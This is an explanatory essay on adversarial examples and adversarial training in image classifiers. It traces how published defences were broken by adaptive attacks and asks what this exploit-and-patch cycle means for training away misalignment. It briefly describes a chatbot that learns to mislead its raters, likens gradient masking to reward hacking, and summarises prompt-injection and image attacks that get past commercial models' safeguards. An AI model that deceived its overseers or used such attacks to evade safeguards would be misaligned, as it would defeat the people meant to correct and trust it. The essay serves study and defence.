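# Patch-and-new-exploit cycles in adversarial robustness research, and what they imply for patching misalignment

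## What adversarial attacks and adversarial training are

Researchers in adversarial robustness study how machine-learning models perform when someone is trying to make them fail. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has found by searching for ways to make a model fail, often one that a person would handle easily. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers collect attacks on a model, label or reward the right responses, and train the model to withstand the attacks. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots. In all three fields, other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, then found attacks that still worked.

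The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, on a photograph of a panda and on a copy with a faint pattern added. The network labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence and the copy a gibbon with 99%, according to *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's popular account of the work. The two pictures look the same to a person. The change was too small to be recorded in the published 8-bit image and existed only in the finer-grained numbers that the network received.

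The pattern came from the network itself. For a picture x with correct label y, the network's error is a function J of the pixel values, and calculus shows for each pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower that error. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises it:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the added pattern and θ is the network's weights. For the panda, ε was 0.007. Such a small shift can change the output because its effects add up over many pixels. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the pattern moves the output by ε·m·n. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, the output moves by 7, although no single input has changed noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this accumulation of tiny effects was also the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks.

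The technique still works on recent systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used methods about a decade old to compute perturbations on publicly available image models. They then submitted the perturbed images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose inner workings they could not inspect. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or pass sexual imagery as harmless, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

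### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They took pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly, and produced near-copies that it labelled "ostrich". Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design and networks trained on entirely separate data. Researchers call this transfer, and it ruled out the explanation that each network had a few accidental flaws of its own.

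In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt at a repair. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data of a small network that classified handwritten digits. The network's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard penalty on large weights, but this doesn't measure resistance to attack.

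Researchers with a background in computer security also found this weakness. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier classified it as a "7", though it barely resembled one. They then simulated attacks on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Adding five to ten almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well using only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them.

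*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the start of the field even earlier, to 2004. Researchers showed that year, before modern deep learning, that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable.

### Average case and worst case

A model's ordinary test score is an average. The tester draws examples at random, counts the errors and divides. Robustness concerns the worst input that an attacker can reach from each of those examples. If L is the loss (a number that grows as the model's output f(x) departs from the correct answer y), then the two quantities are

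average case: E[ L(f(x), y) ]

worst case: E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where E is the average over test examples, D measures how far the altered input x′ lies from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance. The maximum is what causes the trouble. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of an average, whereas the true maximum is usually too expensive to compute, and researchers approximate it by attacking the model as hard as they can. A weak attack gives a flattering answer. The same caution applies to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the limit: a published figure is only as good as the attack behind it.

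*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look identical to one that never fails. But someone who searches for the failure on purpose may find it quickly.

Small adversarial changes can do more damage than larger random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) similarly found that light simulated snow, with flakes placed by an optimiser, did more damage than heavy random snow.

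The difference between random and adversarial noise also matters in training. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues built misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise mostly cancels itself out, and even a large amount of it can lack the particular combinations that an attacker would pick.

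### What a threat model fixes

No system can withstand an attacker who may do anything, including rewriting its weights, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of the limits on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, but has no reason to make it classify a harmless file as malicious. Capabilities cover what the attacker may change. In image research, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a set amount, ε. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage. Knowledge covers what the attacker can see of the model. A white-box attacker has the model and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can only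 submit inputs and see the outputs. Following a convention from cryptography, researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A threat model may also limit how much computing power the attacker can use.

The limits also apply to attackers' claims. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, defeating it with a larger change does not disprove the claim, though it may show that the claim was worth little. Restricting attacks to small changes is convenient because it gives researchers a well-defined problem, but Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly.

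In the Go experiments, the adversary is a program trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, and it may play any legal move. A chatbot's attacker can usually type anything. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a chatbot to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a whole class of prohibited requests. Some developers add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that reads the chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Many also use a red team, people or programs that try to find failures before outsiders do. The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target requests on which an attack works. Its definition varies between studies, so comparing their results is risky.

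### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run old attacks against it. These attacks worked on earlier systems, and the defender may well have built the defence with them in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the defence works and why existing attacks fail against it, then uses that knowledge to design or optimise a new one.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a chatbot will process for a user. One defence marked the trusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search aimed at each defence succeeded more than 95% of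 the time.

A defence can also fail after its inventors have attempted adaptive attacks on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen such published image defences, though no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

### The cycle

An exploit is a repeatable way to make a system fail, and a patch is any change that developers make to stop a known failure, whether they retrain the model or add a filter. The pattern that recurs in this field has five steps:

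1. Someone finds an exploit.
2. The developers train the model on it.
3. The old exploit fails, or works much less often.
4. Someone searches again, this time against the patched model.
5. A new exploit works, and the developers are back at step 2.

Biggio and Roli describe a similar cycle in spam filtering, where defenders responded with new filters instead of retraining. Spammers misspelled telltale words to get past text filters, and in 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached image. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, so spammers covered the images with random noise. Defenders then trained classifiers on visual features, after which image spam declined and spammers moved on to other tricks.

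Step 3 is easy to misinterpret, because an exploit can stop working while the weakness behind it remains. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a classifier that reports only its top label, not its probabilities. An attacker can no longer tell which small changes make the model more likely to call an airplane a cat, but the model still mislabels every image it mislabeled before. The attacker can often get around this by training a substitute model and transferring attacks from it.

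In adversarial training, developers can also go through many rounds of attack and patch before release by generating new attacks against the current version of the model as it trains. The model may still be vulnerable to attacks that outsiders find by searching in ways the training procedure did not.

The cycle ends if no exploit exists within the threat model. This is hard to establish because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out, an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that every attack fails. Failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists, though for some models a mathematical proof can rule out exploits under tightly specified limits.

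The cycle also ends, for practical purposes, if finding an exploit costs more than attackers can pay. Much of ordinary computer security relies on this. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take full control remotely, but that finding one is beyond most attackers. The cost has to be high. Nasr and colleagues would not credit a defence with cryptographic-style security if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. How high depends on the attacker, since a government may be able to pay what a hobbyist cannot.

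### Misalignment, and the question

A model is misaligned when it has aims or behavioural tendencies that its developers did not intend and would reject. For example, developers might train a chatbot on scores from human raters, intending to reward correct answers. Because the raters cannot check everything, the chatbot may instead learn to give whatever answer will convince them, true or false. FAR.AI's essay lists tricking the human overseer among the ways such training can go wrong. The panda case is a different kind of failure, because the network mislabelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon, and we cannot infer anything about its aims from that error.

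Developers who catch the chatbot misleading its raters can collect the cases and train against them, as others have done with altered images and jailbreaks. That training might remove the tendency to mislead, or only the instances that somebody noticed. The history of attacks and patches is the longest record available of what happens when people train away the failures they can find, though how much it reveals about misalignment is an open question.

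## Adversarial training of image classifiers and what it fixes

Adversarial training had its most durable success in 2017, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained an image classifier to withstand small changes to its input images (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*). Stronger attacks that other researchers later developed lowered its measured robust accuracy by only about three percentage points. Earlier versions of the method had failed against slightly better attacks, largely because of the attacks that developers used during training.

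### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an image with correct label y, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and E is an average over images. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, usually every δ that changes no pixel's value by more than ε.

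The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make the attacker's worst damage as small as possible on average. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

If the maximum loss over all allowed changes to an image is close to zero, none of those changes can fool the network, including ones nobody has thought of. That is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. In practice, developers have only the worst image that an attack finds, and they adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that image.

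Danskin's theorem supports this last step. It shows that, for smooth functions, a change of weights that lowers the loss at the true worst case also lowers the maximum loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

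### A linear example

For a linear classifier, we can work out the maximum by hand. Suppose a program sorts pictures into cats and dogs by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. It labels the picture a cat if the total is positive and a dog if it is negative. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average absolute value of 0.01, and one cat photograph has a total of 0.8.

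The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best attack lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the program labels the cat a dog. If the weights were all the same size, an attacker who chose each pixel's direction by tossing a coin would typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

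The worst possible shift is always ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The cat is therefore safe only if it scores more than 1, unless the weights shrink. Training can shrink them by cutting the weights on pixels that carry little information. If only 2,000 pixels keep nonzero weights, with an average absolute value of 0.03, the absolute weights sum to 60 and the worst attack moves the score by 0.6, which is too little to change the classification of a photograph that still scores 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect in their digit classifier, whose weights became noticeably more localised after adversarial training.

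Deep networks are harder to attack optimally because the slope of the loss varies with the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an ordinary image to an adversarial copy crossed many linear pieces of the network's function, more than paths in random directions did. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that deep networks behave almost linearly around each image. It also means that an attacker who measures the slope only once may miss the most damaging change to the image.

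### One step or many

The attack behind the panda example measures the slope once. Its name is the fast gradient sign method, and training with it goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Shift every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss under the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the shifted images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

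Multi-step training replaces step 2 with a search. The attack begins at a random point within the limit, shifts each pixel by a small amount α, and measures the slope again from the new position. Whenever a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the attack pulls it back to the limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, and each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

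where xₜ is the altered image after t steps and Π is the operation that pulls stray pixels back. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their training attack took seven steps of size 2.

Searching with an N-step attack makes training roughly N times slower, which is why researchers kept returning to the one-step version.

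### How one-step training goes wrong

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step training to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They replaced half the images in each batch with attacked copies and drew ε at random for each copy, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value. Accuracy against one-step attacks with ε = 8 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the network's 77.6% on unaltered images, so anyone who tested only with one-step attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved.

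Against a multi-step attack of the same size, the adversarially trained network got 3.0% right, and a network without adversarial training got 1.8%. Against another multi-step attack, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the other, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried using multi-step attacks during training, but this did not improve robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

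Kurakin and colleagues also found that when they both trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, the network classified attacked images much more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push each pixel, in a simple, predictable way. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the pattern, and called the effect label leaking. They also checked Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to have drawn attention at the time.

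Their explanation may be incomplete. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even without correct labels. According to that paper, one-step training can reshape the loss so that a step in the direction that should raise it lowers it instead, and leaking can follow from any one-step training.

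*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general diagnosis. A network can achieve a low loss in one-step training in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image does much damage. Or its loss can become so sharply curved near each training image that the slope there is a poor guide to which changes do damage. The attack then produces harmless images, and the training loss falls even though the network has not become robust. Tramèr and colleagues compared this second outcome to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

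They tested the idea on the network from the ImageNet experiment by comparing attacks computed on that network with attacks computed on others. An attacker normally does best with the target's own weights. An undefended network of the same design misclassified 69.6% of images from an attack on its own weights and at most 43.8% of those from attacks on other networks. The adversarially trained network instead misclassified 26.6% of images from an attack on its own weights and 36.3% of those from an attack on an undefended network. It was still vulnerable, but an attacker could no longer reliably find its weaknesses from its own gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier results had hinted faintly at this, since their trained classifier misclassified 19.6% of adversarial examples computed on another network and 17.9% of those computed on itself.

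As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken those attacks by distorting the gradients of the network being trained. The resulting network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which attackers could not see its weights. But Mądry and colleagues note that when an attacker has the weights, PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

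### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step attacks and tested them with a strong version of PGD that took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. A network would become reasonably robust and then, within a couple of passes through the training data, fall to 0% under PGD. Throughout the collapse it went on resisting the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Whether it happened depended on details that look trivial:

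| Where the training attack starts | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point within the limit | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point within the limit | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point within the limit | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

All four networks perform well on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues suspected that the failures came from a lack of variety in the training attacks. An attack that starts at the original image and takes one full step changes each pixel by exactly +ε, exactly −ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, the damaging changes did tend to lie between those values. A step of 16/255 has a similar flaw, because it pushes every pixel to the edge of the allowed range wherever it starts.

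With the random start and some standard techniques for fast training, Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original procedure took about 80 hours. So the training attack does not have to be strong, as long as it covers the whole range of allowed changes. A stronger attack still helped somewhat, since seven-step training with the same fast-training techniques reached 50.69%, though it took over an hour.

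*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that networks trained with a random start and the recommended settings still occasionally collapsed. It attributes the random start's success mainly to letting training recover from a collapse, and finds that recovery becomes less likely late in training. Wong and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute: run a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each pass through the data, and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, the network in the first row of the table kept 38.86% robust accuracy instead of losing all of it, though its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%. The check works because its attack differs from the one used in training, and the training loss alone would not have revealed the collapse.

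### The result that held

Mądry and colleagues had to show that PGD comes close to the maximum loss, since otherwise their networks might have had the same hidden weakness. For each of several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points. It ended in many different places, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that any attack that relies on gradients would do no better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could still be a few isolated changes that do far more damage but that a search from random points would almost never find.

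Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could classify images after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a network with layers ten times as wide as the standard one. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, down from 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% under their strongest attack, a 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They published the networks and invited others to attack them.

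*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a tougher standard test. Croce and Hein had noticed that researchers often overestimated robustness because they ran PGD badly. One problem is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck well short of the maximum. The other arises when a network assigns almost all probability to one class. The slope of the usual loss is then so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions.

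Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without using slopes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so a developer cannot weaken the test by tuning it poorly.

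Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and, for 13 of them, measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, they list the reported accuracy as 47.04%, slightly higher than in the original paper, and measured 44.04%. For the group's MNIST network, the figure fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found more failures on the MNIST network than either version of PGD did; the conjecture about PGD covers only attackers who use gradients. Several newer defences reported to beat the 2017 network were considerably weaker than it.

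Researchers can check such figures against proofs for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with PGD at ε = 0.3 and tested it at ε = 0.1. It classified 97.66% of the images correctly under attack, but an exact calculation put its true worst-case accuracy at 96.7%, so the attack had missed failures on about one image in a hundred. Croce and Hein tested another MNIST network, which had a proof of at least 93.32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures. The exact calculation was too slow for Wong and colleagues' network at ε = 0.3 and for networks on larger datasets. The evidence for the CIFAR-10 results is still that many capable people have attacked the networks and lowered their measured accuracy only slightly.

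Mądry and colleagues trained a network against one attack, and the patch worked almost as well against later ones, including one that works on a different principle. The fix is partial, since the network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked photographs. It also applies only within the stated limit. On MNIST, accuracy falls sharply once the attacker can change pixel values by slightly more than 0.3.

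### Standings and scaling

Since 2020, *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack to compare defences under fixed limits. Because developers may fit their defences to a standard test, the leaderboard's maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) examined how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, using 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard that were published between 2018 and 2024. It still describes AutoAttack as the widely accepted test.

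Robust accuracy has risen a good deal under the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. In 2020 the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison, which had additional training data, reached 59.53%. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a later version of the RobustBench table. The table's top entry, published in 2023, has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images, and the runner-up has 70.69% robust accuracy. Both networks trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

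ImageNet classifiers are harder to make robust than CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 classified 63.4% of unaltered photographs correctly and 27.6% under AutoAttack, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues' fast training reached a similar accuracy, about 30%, under PGD with the same limit.

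Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from more data and larger networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured this trend and also ran tests on people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises the CIFAR-10 work as showing that robust accuracy grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some attacked images fool people as well. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a change within the attack's limit can sometimes make it unclear what the picture shows, so the original label is no longer a fair standard. If the 90% estimate is right, the leading network of 2023 was still about 19 points below the ceiling.

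## How image defences were broken after publication

Few published image defences held up as well as Mądry and colleagues' network. Between 2017 and 2020, three surveys re-tested about thirty such defences, and almost all turned out to be much weaker than their inventors had reported. The attackers usually broke them by working out why earlier attacks had failed, without needing a bigger change to the image.

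The broken defences often relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Such a defence spoils the gradient, the slope that attackers follow, without making the classifier any harder to fool, so attacks fail even though the adversarial examples still exist. Networks trained on one-step attacks learn to obfuscate their own gradients. Athalye and colleagues focused on defences whose design obfuscates gradients, and they found three types.

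### Three types of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence rounds something off. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient attack cannot use it to choose how to change the pixel.

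Athalye and colleagues got round this with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but computes the slope as if the awkward step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, and the cleaned image g(x) looks much like the original x. In that case the attacker can pretend, for the slope only, that cleaning does nothing:

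∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the current altered image. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 50% under attack on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the reported accuracy was 80%, but this fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

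Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defence enlarged each photograph by a random amount and added a random border. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so attackers average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

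Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass. The gradient through the whole chain is a product of many factors, so it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a different variable, z, and building the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the defence's cleaning step g leaves the image unchanged, meaning g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then only needs the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and can compute it without going through the repeated passes.

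Defense-GAN redraws each handwritten digit with a generative network before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found digits that the generator could draw accurately but the classifier still got wrong, so the defence would have failed completely if the redrawing had been perfect. In practice, the redrawing was imprecise and accidentally spoiled some attacks. Using BPDA, they succeeded 45% of the time.

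Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and did not offer a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. They could not dispute the claims of the other two, which both used adversarial training. These were Mądry and colleagues' method and cascade adversarial training, which had claimed only 16% accuracy under a tighter limit. Because the study covered every eligible paper, a choice of easy targets cannot explain the result.

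### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. Six worked noticeably less well than claimed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

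One detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the pictures, where the pixels are nearly always black and standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

Another method more closely resembled the exploit-and-patch cycle. Its inventors generated adversarial digits, gave them their own label, and retrained the network to use it. The retrained network caught 98.5% of new attacks computed on the original network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool the undefended original.

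Adding more detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not significantly more resilient than the individual defences against an attacker who targeted the whole combination.

By 2020 researchers had acted on much of this criticism. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still bypassed all thirteen defences they selected. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they did not drop any after seeing the results.

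One of the thirteen defences was designed to disrupt gradients. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the network's output jump. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

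Another defence added random noise to each input and measured how far the classifier's scores moved, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. This is true of the examples that standard attacks produce, because those attacks either stop just past the boundary between two labels or push the classifier to extreme confidence. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that matched the scores of an ordinary image from another category. Once they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught none of these adversarial examples, although its claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

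Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with methods already in the literature, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. A common mistake among defenders was to test a new defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, largely unchanged.

### A defence that improved under attack

Sabre, which a leading computer security conference accepted for 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its inventors reported that attacks succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. Other results in their paper should have worried reviewers. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to over 95% under a multi-step attack. On one image dataset, the network reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its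 full range. That accuracy is impossible against a competent attacker, who could turn every image into the same grey square.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke Sabre with a one-line change to the code. The inventors revised the code three times, and each time another tiny change was enough, except on MNIST in the second version:

| Version of Sabre | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
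|---|---|---|
| Original code | Stopped replacing the filter's true slope with a crude estimate | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Rounds pixel values, with a faulty slope that points away from adversarial examples | Used a BPDA estimate for the rounding step | 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Rounds values to eight levels inside the filter | Ignored the rounding while computing the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
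| Removes all rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The 79% on MNIST is less impressive than it looks, because that version of the defence turned every pixel pure black or pure white, and earlier work had found that this step alone limits attackers to a 13% success rate. Carlini's attack succeeded 21% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result for the same version comes from a network Carlini trained himself, because the inventors had not yet released theirs.

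The last row is probably the break that Carlini demonstrates in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He does not name the defence. The network starts at 92% accuracy, and the inventors' own attack raises accuracy to 100% on a sample of images. Carlini reasons that if following the slope one way makes the network better, following it the other way should make it worse. He reverses the direction by changing one character, and accuracy drops to 5%.

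Sabre's developers replied that their method filters noisier inputs more heavily, which would explain the higher accuracy under attack. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and considered an attack designed specifically against Sabre to be future work. Carlini answered that hundreds of published defences already withstand a fixed list of attacks.

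### The recurring error

In case after case, the evaluators ran an attack, saw it fail and gave the defence the credit. They seldom checked whether the attack was working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that it is not:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack.
- An attacker who cannot see the weights does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
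- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. An attack with full access to the network left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images computed on a different network reduced it to 67%.

The signs are good evidence of a problem when they appear, but their absence proves little. Researchers nevertheless began to use the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that passed all five checks. On 100 categories of ImageNet photographs, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 65.44% to 70.26%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the slope over 25 draws of the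 noise, accuracy was 62.70%, lower than for the same network undefended.

### Changes of a kind the defence never faced

A defence can also do what its inventors claimed and still fail, because an attacker changes the image in a way the threat model left out. Athalye and colleagues stayed within each paper's own threat model, so their breaks are not of this kind.

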